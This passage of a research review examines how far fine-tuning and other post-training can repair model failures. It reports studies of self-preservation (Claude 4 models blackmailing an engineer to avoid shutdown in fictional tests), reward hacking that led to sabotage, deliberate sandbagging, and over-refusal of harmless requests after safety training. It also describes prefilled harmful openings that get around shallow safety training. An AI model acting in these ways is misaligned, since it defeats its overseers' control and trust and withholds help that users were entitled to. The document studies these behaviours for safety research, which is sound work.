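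It is debatable whether a model that succeeds with such a hint already had the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if it succeeds with a reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator but can't give it a French–English dictionary. A hint that supplies the key idea falls somewhere between the two. A model that succeeds with the hint can carry out the rest of the solution, but it still can't reliably find the idea itself.

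Xing and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning could repair the failures. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which together had failed 341 times on the 182 problems. In 294 of these cases, the model also could not name the key idea. Telling it the idea was enough for it to solve the problem in half of those cases (147).

Xing and colleagues used 709 problems from doctoral qualifying exams, with human-written proofs, as training material. They tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the reference proof guides the model word by word as it writes its own answer. They counted a failure as repaired if the model later solved the problem without a hint.

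| | Key idea had been enough | Key idea had not been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before training | 147 | 147 |
| Repaired by supervised fine-tuning | 30 (20.4%) | 10 (6.8%) |
| Repaired by self-distillation | 31 (21.1%) | 12 (8.2%) |

Training was about three times as likely to fix a failure if the hint had worked on it, and the difference ran in the same direction for all three model sizes. But the hint test is a weak guide to any single failure, because training fixed only about one in five even when the hint had worked.

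A failed repair is equally weak evidence about what the model lacked. The key idea was enough in 50% of the 294 failures. That share was 75% among the failures that supervised fine-tuning repaired and 46% among those it did not. A developer who sees no improvement after one round of training therefore has almost no evidence from the trial that the model lacks the ability.

Training also caused new errors. Supervised fine-tuning repaired 40 of the 294 failures, but the three models together ended up with 12 fewer correct answers than before. They must therefore have failed at least 52 of the 205 problems they had previously solved, or about a quarter. Self-distillation left them with 8 fewer correct answers.

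Some of these changes were probably due to chance. The scores are consistent with one attempt per problem, and a model may solve a hard problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Chance could also explain part of the threefold difference, if the problems that needed only a hint were ones the model nearly solved anyway. Running the untrained models again would show how many failures disappear without training.

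Xing and colleagues then changed the method but kept the same models and training problems. In their version of self-distillation, ABSORB, the guiding copy sees the key idea instead of the full proof, and there is a limit on how strongly it can push the model away from words that the model prefers. The changes in the number of problems solved, out of 182, were:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation | ABSORB |
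|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −2 | +7 | +9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −11 | −9 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1 | −6 | +2 |

A developer who had tried only the first two methods on the 9-billion-parameter model would have concluded that training does harm. ABSORB hardly changed how often the two larger models could name the key idea, so they seem to have become better at solving problems but not at stating why the solution works.

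### More data of the same kind, or data of another kind

A trial can also fail because its examples lack the information the model needs. The best-studied case is the *reversal curse*, named in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A".

Berglund and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional celebrities, so that pretraining could not have supplied the answers. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes two sets of training sentences, one in which the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and one in which the description came first. No celebrity appeared in both sets. Models trained on one order failed to generalise to the other.

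*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a simple explanation. Most language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. The Barrington sentence trains the model to produce the film's title after the director's name. It doesn't directly train the model to produce the name after the title, which is what answering a question about who directed the film requires.

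More sentences in the original order would only train the model in the same direction again. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem remains even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to be very common and most to be rare. However much text a developer collects, many facts will appear only a few times, and possibly in only one order.

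Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each passage twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, while keeping chosen phrases such as names intact. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained in the usual way. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* examines a change to the training objective rather than the data. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which reduces the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already traced the curse partly to the training objective.

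Researchers still disagree about how completely data alone can solve the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success with ordinary left-to-right models after adding a special kind of example to the training data, and argues that the curse is not a fundamental limit of such models. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) finds, however, that repairs work only if training makes the model predict the item that originally came first, and that the model then seems to store the two directions as separate entries. On that account, the repair teaches each fact a second time instead of giving the model a general ability to reverse facts.

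The reversal curse is therefore patchable for a known list of facts. A company that wants its chatbot to identify products from their descriptions can fine-tune it on sentences that put the description before the name. Repairing every fact from pretraining is a much larger job and may require different pretraining data or a long stage of continued pretraining. The company can check whether it has repaired more than the listed facts by testing the chatbot on products that had no description-first sentences in the fine-tuning data.

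### When a failed trial misleads

The simplest objection to any failed trial is that a better training recipe could have worked. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Fastino Labs, shows how much the recipe can matter. Its automated system tried a series of recipes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored the results on a test of school science questions. The model started at 5.3%. Random guessing on questions with four options would score about 25%, so the model was probably not giving its answers in the required form. Training on the format raised the score to 61.3%, training on written-out reasoning raised it to 68.6%, and a combination of methods reached 72.6%. The next five attempts all did worse.

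A developer who stopped after the first improvement could have mistaken 61% for the model's limit. Careless training can also make a model worse. Atreja and colleagues retrained models on simulated records of product use, some of which contained errors, and a naive approach lowered performance by up to 43 points.

Trying many recipes is expensive, but a developer can discard some unpromising ones early. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted the result of a full fine-tuning run from properties of the dataset and a 100-step trial run. On 370 runs held back for testing, 95% of the predictions came within 3 percentage points of the true score. Such a prediction can't rule out a better recipe, because it applies to only one dataset and one choice of settings.

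The quality of the examples can matter more than their number. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this with *password-locked models*, which they trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They therefore knew each model had the ability, and they tried to recover it by fine-tuning without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each short answer carries less information. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below its full level, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning still often worked when the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise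 a good answer.

Fine-tuning trials are harder to interpret for tasks that people can't do well themselves. Human demonstrations may be too poor to bring out what the model can do, in which case the ability will seem to be missing. Reinforcement learning can help only if someone can judge the answers and the model sometimes produces a good one.

Password-locked models are also artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of the locks by fine-tuning, which earlier research on the internals of fine-tuned networks suggests may leave only a thin wrapper around the original ability. Results were broadly similar when they built the lock in from the start of training. However, some locks are harder to open. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes password-locked models designed to resist elicitation. On a coding task, prompting failed to bring out their hidden ability, and only fine-tuning worked.

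A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance every time, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor can't treat a sudden improvement as proof of sandbagging. If the training fixes the poor performance, a developer who only wants it fixed doesn't need to know whether it was deliberate.

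Developers can also use password-locked models to check their own trials. Before relying on a negative result, a developer can lock a similar ability in a copy of the model and see whether the same fine-tuning method recovers it. If the method fails to recover an ability that is certainly there, its failure in the original trial is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

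### Which behaviours a model can reach

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples can produce strong reasoning performance, and infers that the ability was already in the pretrained model. It concludes that pretraining limits how capable a model can become, and that later training cannot bring out an ability the model did not acquire during pretraining.

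This claim is true by definition if "bringing out" excludes teaching, but it is too strong as a claim about everything post-training can do. During fine-tuning, Berglund and colleagues' models learned facts about invented people that the pretraining data could not have contained. The claim is more plausible for broad skills such as mathematical reasoning, where a small set of examples can't cover everything the skill involves.

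In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) classify training by whether it changes which behaviours the model can practically reach with a limited budget for sampling and search. Training that makes already reachable behaviours more frequent is elicitation, while training that brings new behaviours within reach is *capability creation*. They hold that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can create capabilities, and reject the common view that the first only imitates while the second discovers new abilities.

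Their argument uses a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If the original model answered correctly once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model would do so about 96% of the time. The original model could already produce the answer, even though the improvement looks like a new ability. If the original model answered correctly once in a billion attempts, the trained model would still succeed only about once in 45,000. In practice it might not improve at all, because it would almost never produce a correct answer to reward during training.

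Supervised fine-tuning can go further than reinforcement learning if the demonstrations come from a stronger model or an extensive search, because they can show the model solutions it would almost never have found. Reinforcement learning can also create abilities, but it needs a way to get beyond the model's usual answers, such as tools or a search through intermediate steps.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

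- The model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training makes it more consistent.
- The behaviour is rare but appears if the model makes enough attempts.
- The behaviour lies behind several unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling rarely finds it.
- The behaviour is effectively impossible for the original model, and increasing the frequency of its existing answers won't help.

Before doing any training, a developer can look for the second situation by letting the model attempt the same problem many times. A model that succeeds once per 1,000 attempts on average has about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The developer also needs a reliable way to check the answers, because a model would soon pick the right option on a multiple-choice test by luck.

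Whether an ability counts as within a model's reach depends on how hard testers try to elicit it. Li and Liu don't offer a single way to measure this, and a behaviour that doesn't appear in 100 attempts may appear in 100,000. A company that reports its model lacks an ability should therefore state how many attempts it allowed, which tools the model had and what training it tried.

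## Measurements inside the network

In a fine-tuning trial, the developer trains the model and looks only at its answers. Anyone who has the model's *weights*, the stored values of its parameters, can also examine how it gets from the question to the answer. This can show whether the model had the information it needed, and sometimes where the processing went wrong, but it helps less in choosing a repair than one might expect.

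### Three ways to look inside

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer updates that list. These lists are the model's *internal states*. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Researchers mostly use three tools to study them:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from the internal states, such as the colour of a car in a photograph. If it works on new examples, the states contain that information.
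- *Activation patching* means copying internal states from a run in which the model answered correctly into a run in which it failed, usually one layer at a time. If the answer becomes correct, the copied states carried enough information to prevent the failure.
- *Ablation* means switching off one part of the network, often by setting its output to zero. If a wrong answer then becomes right, that part was contributing to the error.

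Probes are easy to overinterpret, because a model may hold information that it never uses. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, to find which of four squiggles in one image exactly matched a marked squiggle in another. The model was right 41% of the time, while a probe reading its internal state just before the answer was right 64% of the time. Removing or amplifying the part of the state that the probe relied on changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the model's answer evidently didn't depend on what the probe was reading.

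A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the information is absent. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes work that tested two kinds of probe on the same image encoder. One could tell which colour belonged to which shape, while the other, which averaged over the whole image, did poorly on cluttered scenes.

### Missing information and unused information

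Despite these problems, probes can help distinguish two causes of error that look identical from outside. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studied two 7-billion-parameter models that answered questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model was wrong, a probe checked whether its internal states contained both the object and the correct answer. Both were present in an estimated 84% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's.

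Since the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also worked out a minimum. They added visual noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found no evidence:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (no evidence found in original images ÷ no evidence found in noisy images)

For example, if the probe finds nothing in 16% of the original errors and 70% of the noisy versions, the minimum is about 77%. This assumes the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as when it is noisy. The actual minimums were 77.5% and 61%.

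Veikherman and colleagues then tried to repair both kinds of error by making the models pay more attention to the part of the image that contained the object. This corrected 25% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The probe therefore helped predict which errors could be repaired this way, though three-quarters of those expected to be easier to repair remained. The method also needs someone to mark the object's position first.

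Probes can also reveal knowledge that repeated sampling misses. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. A developer who sees no success in 1,000 attempts therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the fact. But the researchers had to supply the correct answer before the probe could rank it, and a model that can recognise an answer may still need training to produce it.

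### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

If a model can have an ability it doesn't use, fine-tuning might work mostly by changing when the model uses that ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small transformers whose training they controlled completely. In one experiment, they trained a model to count a letter in a string, almost always *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared one more time than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

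After fine-tuning, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count a's, but probes could still read the number of a's from its internal states. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons (single processing units) restored much of its earlier performance. Jain and colleagues called the thin layer of new behaviour a *wrapper*. Retraining the model to count a's was also faster than teaching a model that had never learned to, though sometimes only modestly, at about 3,000 training steps against 4,500. Larger changes during fine-tuning did more damage to the original ability.

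Jain and colleagues repeated the test on models that wrote short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them on twists again. The fairest comparison is between models that started from the same point:

| Retraining steps | Twists "removed" by fine-tuning (two versions) | Twists never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
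| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

With a wrapper, a small change is enough to bring out an ability, but later training may bring back a behaviour that a developer tried to remove. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws this conclusion about training models to refuse harmful requests. In that case, word-by-word measurements offer a more direct test.

Researchers have since tested the idea on much larger models, and the results depend on the kind of training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each pairing a base model with a version trained to reason in writing. They built hybrids in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the two versions predicted different next tokens, the researchers shifted the base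 model's internal state towards a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. They used the trained version to determine when to make the shift and which type of step to use.

For models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement on mathematics problems, although the researchers nudged only 5 to 12% of tokens. Replacing the nudges with random ones of the same size made the base model worse. For models fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, the hybrids recovered only 11%. The difference persisted at 32 billion parameters, where the hybrids recovered 49 to 94% after reinforcement learning and 12 to 32% after such fine-tuning. This fits Li and Liu's view that demonstrations from a stronger model can take a model beyond its existing behaviours, but Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure could also mean that their method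 failed to find the right nudges.

The wrapper account also seems weaker where the original model performs badly. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on arithmetic tasks that the models had mostly failed. They traced the *circuit* for each task, meaning the parts of the network most responsible for performing it and the connections between them. The connections changed two to three times as much as the parts did. Earlier studies that found only small additions had often used tasks the models could already do. It is therefore reasonable to expect a thin wrapper when fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, rather than teaching it a new one.

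### Where a failure sits and how well it can be repaired

Patching may help a developer predict repairs. If a failure passes through one small part of the network, a small correction there might fix it. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They reworded 677 grade-school mathematics problems without changing their meaning, either replacing the names or changing the number format, as in "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a failure whenever a model solved the original but not the reworded version.

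For 60 failures in each model, the researchers copied internal states from the run on the original problem into the run on the reworded one, trying each layer. They then attempted to repair a larger set of failures. The most successful method, *steering*, adds the average difference between the internal states for original and reworded problems to the model's states as it runs.

| Model | Failed after rewording | Rescued by patching | Repaired by steering |
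|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |

Fine-tuning a few chosen layers gave nearly the same repair rates: 11.3%, 7.2% and 4.9%. The model whose failures were easiest to locate was also the easiest to repair by both methods. On a standard test, a gap as large as the one between Llama and Mistral would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap between Llama and Qwen could be due to chance.

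The link between patching and repair is weak because it rests on three models, which also differ in their training data and design. Patching rescued slightly more failures in Mistral than in Qwen, but steering repaired more in Qwen. Han and colleagues compared whole models, so their results don't show that repairs fixed the same individual failures that patching rescued. They also didn't try repairs at randomly chosen layers, which would show whether the choice of layer mattered.

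Even in Llama, patching rescued 72% of failures and repair only 12%. Patching has an unfair advantage because it copies internal states from a run in which the model solved the same problem. A repair has to work on problems for which no such run exists.

Whether a failure counts as located also depends on the tool. Patching rescued none of Qwen's 60 failures, but switching off a single feed-forward block rescued 29 of them. Some of those rescues may be luck, since the researchers tried every layer and needed only one to succeed.

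A developer could reasonably treat a high rescue rate as a reason to try a small, targeted repair first. A low rate doesn't mean the failure is built into the design, because a product could convert "5 dollars" to "$5" before the text reaches the model, which would fix many of these failures wherever in the network they arise.

### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

An older result seems to contradict even this modest link. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a form of patching called *causal tracing* to find where GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, stores facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might put the probability of "Seattle" at 92%. Scrambling the model's internal representation of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. Causal tracing then restores the original states a few layers at a time, and the layers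 that bring "Seattle" back carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts to the layers of a model that carried them, then edited the weights one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer instead. The tracing results did little to predict which edits would work. At the layer normally used for editing, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

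The main editing method succeeded almost completely at nearly every layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes.

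A successful repair at one place in a network is poor evidence that the failure came from there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed most closely tied to truthful answers in a 7-billion-parameter model. Optimised edits to those heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the full model, but so did edits to many random sets of 16. Editing a single head worked equally well for five of the 24 heads they tried at random.

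These findings are compatible with *Fragile Reasoning*. Han and colleagues asked whether a model with concentrated failures is easier to repair than one with scattered failures, while Hase and colleagues asked whether the best place to change a particular fact is the place that carries it. Hase and colleagues also replaced correct answers with false ones rather than repairing errors. Concentrated failures could be easier to fix even if the exact place of the fix matters very little.

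Zhang's study of image matching measured how much it matters which part of a network is trained. Zhang used the exact-copy task to identify 32 attention heads that compared the images, then trained only those heads on a harder task, matching corresponding points on two different objects of the same kind. Accuracy on the harder task rose from 43% to 71%. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers gave 68%, about 3 points less. Spreading a similar number of adjustable parameters across all layers, without choosing a location, gave 79%.

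Where a model is edited might matter more for side effects, but the evidence is mixed. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), editing parts chosen by studying how the model retrieves facts about athletes did less damage to its other abilities than editing parts chosen by causal tracing. But in a second model that Zhang studied, training the located heads on the harder task cut accuracy at matching exact copies from 53% to 37%, while training random heads cut it only to 47%.

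### Access to weights and the limits for frontier models

Probes, patching and ablation all require access to a model's internal states, and in practice usually to its weights. Researchers can study open-weight models freely, but only the developer can do this work on most leading commercial models, unless it gives access to outsiders such as regulators. Computing time is a smaller obstacle for models of this size. Zhang's full study took about 90 hours of chip time, mostly on a single graphics card.

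Without access to a model's weights, outsiders have to infer what it contains from its answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested. Many of these models' errors came from failing to recall a stored fact, and letting the models reason before answering recovered a substantial share. These results suggest that unused knowledge remains common in much larger models, but they can't show where in the network recall fails.

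The studies of small models also don't settle whether frontier models' failures sit in one place, or whether their fine-tuning is a thin wrapper. The largest model in the wrapper studies had 32 billion parameters and was tested only on mathematics. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examined a single model with 1 billion parameters and leaves open whether the patterns it found hold at other sizes.

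Patching also requires a successful run that closely matches the failed one. Such a run is easy to produce when two problems differ only by a name or a dollar sign. But when an AI agent goes wrong several hours into a software project, there may be no matching success to copy from, and the mistake may occur thousands of words before the final answer. Han and colleagues examined only the point where the model gives its answer, and they note that rewording a problem may also disrupt earlier steps.

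## Tests of how deep safety training goes

Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests mostly in post-training, so safety training is a patch by the definition used here. In small networks, fine-tuning left thin wrappers around old abilities, and safety training may likewise change a model less than its answers suggest. It can affect only the first words of an answer, or only situations like those the developer trained on, and researchers have tests for both limits.

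### Comparing a model with its untrained version, word by word

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes *shallow safety training* (the paper's term is "shallow safety alignment"), which mainly changes the first few words of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour nearly as it was.

They measured this on two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each of which exists as a base model and as a safety-trained version. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model. Both versions then read the same request and the same answer, and at each position the researchers compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the next token. The measure of difference is the *KL divergence*:

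KL = sum over possible next tokens of p(trained) × log₂[p(trained) ÷ p(base)]

The divergence between the trained and base versions is zero if they make identical predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. If the trained version gives the refusal token a probability of 95% and the base version gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.9 bits. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, if the trained version gives a 2% chance to a token that would begin a refusal and the base version gives it 1%, the divergence is less than 0.01 bits.

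For both Llama and Gemma, the curve is high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. On a harmful answer, a low curve means that the trained version continues much as the base model would. People can exploit this weakness to get harmful answers from models that normally refuse. A low curve on a refusal would be harmless, because any model can finish a refusal that has already begun.

The curve shows where two models differ, but not whether the difference at the start makes the trained one safe. Two other experiments address this question. In the first, Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their answers with a stock refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests without a set opening, but to only 2% when its answer began "I apologize, but I cannot". Other openings were less effective, with rates of up to 16%. Most of the safe behaviour can therefore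 come from a few opening words, and the trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time.

In the second experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on a harmless task, summarising conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's predictions that was much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. The rate rose only to 3.2% and the summaries were almost as good, so protecting the opening words preserved most of the safety training. Gemma's rate hardly moved under ordinary fine-tuning on the same task (1.8% to 2.0%), so later training does not always weaken shallow safety training this much.

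### Why ordinary training changes the opening most

The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero by lowering only the probability of the first token.

The usual training examples don't discourage this shortcut. People write the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and nobody naturally writes a few sentences of bomb-making instructions and then refuses to continue. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, but once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training almost never penalizes it for how it would continue after a harmful opening.

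Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how networks learn. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", a base model already predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well. Training adjusts a network in proportion to how wrong its predictions are, so these later tokens teach it little. If the base model gives each later token a probability of at least 1 − ε, they prove that, when safety training starts, the effect of a small weight change on its predictions there is below

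C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the network's raw scores. At a probability of 99% the limit is 0.14C, and at 99.99% it is 0.014C.

Real models are much less certain than the proof assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the formula gives a limit of C, which is no restriction. The measurements support the general idea, but the theorem doesn't establish how shallow an actual model's training will be.

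*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) goes further and attributes shallowness to the structure of training itself. It argues that early tokens receive learning signals from many parts of the answer because they influence every later prediction, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. This would apply to both supervised fine-tuning and the common forms of reinforcement learning. If this were the full explanation, no choice of examples would help much, and shallowness would be a limit of post-training in general.

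### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues tested a change to the training examples. They wrote 256 *safety recovery examples*, in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches abruptly to a refusal. Half the time the model trained on an ordinary refusal, and half the time on a refusal that came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers.

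After recovery training, the KL curve rose at the later positions, as intended. When an answer had already started badly, the original Llama model produced harmful content in 42 to 57% of cases, depending on the length of that start. The retrained model did so in 3 to 5% of cases. Its win rate against an older model in a comparison of general usefulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also resisted two other kinds of attack better, although one of them still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time.

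This result is evidence against the view that post-training is inherently shallow, because the method was ordinary fine-tuning and only the examples had changed. It also fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation. The model assigns a very low probability to a refusal that begins at the fiftieth token of a harmful answer, so training on one produces a strong learning signal at a position where ordinary refusals produce almost none.

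But recovery training also works only to a limited depth. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models on answers with much longer harmful beginnings. At 500 tokens, the safety-trained Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four sets of requests. A version with recovery training refused in 47 to 61%, so it still failed about half the time. The researchers conclude that this kind of training moves the point of failure deeper into the answer without removing it. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot" in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that changed course in some other way.

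### Whether the model still detects harm late in an answer

A model that continues a harmful answer might no longer represent the harm internally, or it might represent the harm without using that information. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues used the short marker that opens the assistant's turn in chat models. In safety training, the refusal normally comes straight after this marker. The researchers inserted it again partway through an answer and trained a probe to tell harmful answers from harmless ones at that point.

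The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time across several families of open models. Probing the last word of the answer worked considerably worse. The signal became clearer as the answer went on, presumably because there was more harmful text to detect.

The researchers also tested whether the models could act on this signal. When they inserted the marker and let the model continue, most of the well-trained models stopped and refused more than 95% of the time, however long the harmful beginning was. Claude Sonnet 4 had refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but with the marker it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500. Because the researchers had not changed any weights, the repair must have elicited an ability to recognise harm and refuse that these models already had.

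DeepSeek's model was an exception. Inserting the marker produced fewer refusals, but the probe still detected harm almost perfectly, so a developer could use it to block harmful answers.

### Moving the early decision instead of spreading it

If the beginning of an answer largely determines the rest, a developer could also try to improve the beginning without changing that. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write three things in order: an assessment of what the user wants, a decision to comply or refuse, and the reply. The simpler version of their method used reinforcement learning on conversations already known to be harmful or harmless, and rewarded the model whenever it made the correct decision and then wrote a reply.

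The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions, both using the new format, was now spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. The effect of safety training was still concentrated early, but in the model's assessment of the request rather than in a stock apology.

Ma and colleagues tested this on conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages. The safety figures are averages over five benchmarks:

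| Model | Version | Safe replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| | New format, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| | New format, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| | New format, no training | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| | New format, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% |

Most of Llama's improvement came from the training, while Qwen gained slightly more from the format. As a side effect, both models refused more requests that they should have answered. On a second, harder set of harmless requests, both trained models refused more than half, up from 30% and 16% originally. A developer of a general chatbot might well call that a failed repair, but a bank that wants its assistant to stick to account questions might not mind.

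The safety scores also obscure a weakness on conversations written by human testers, where the trained Llama model was safe only 58.5% of the time. Every conversation in the study followed a fixed script, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Their claim to have removed the single weak point that shallow training creates therefore goes beyond their evidence.

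On this evidence, shallow safety training looks mostly patchable. Three repairs made it less shallow without new pretraining, and one of them needed no training at all. The default recipe produces shallow safety because of the examples it uses. Nobody has shown a repair that holds at every depth and against every kind of attack while leaving harmless requests alone. For a developer who requires all of that, the failure may still be built in.

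### From chat to agents

A refusal that holds throughout a response can still be limited to conversations, where developers have long done most of their safety training. Models now also work as *agents*, which use tools to send email, edit files or run programs.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned rewards (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). The model learned to cheat, and other bad behaviour followed, including attempts at sabotage. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the bad behaviour persisted in agentic tasks. A developer who had tested only in chat would have concluded the repair had worked. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that helped.

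*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports a similar gap in commercial models that nobody had taught to cheat. Anthropic had tested Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down, and the models sometimes did so. Nearly all their harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think the models relied instead on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

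The obvious repair was to train on dilemmas like those in the test. The researchers tried several versions and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 then misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
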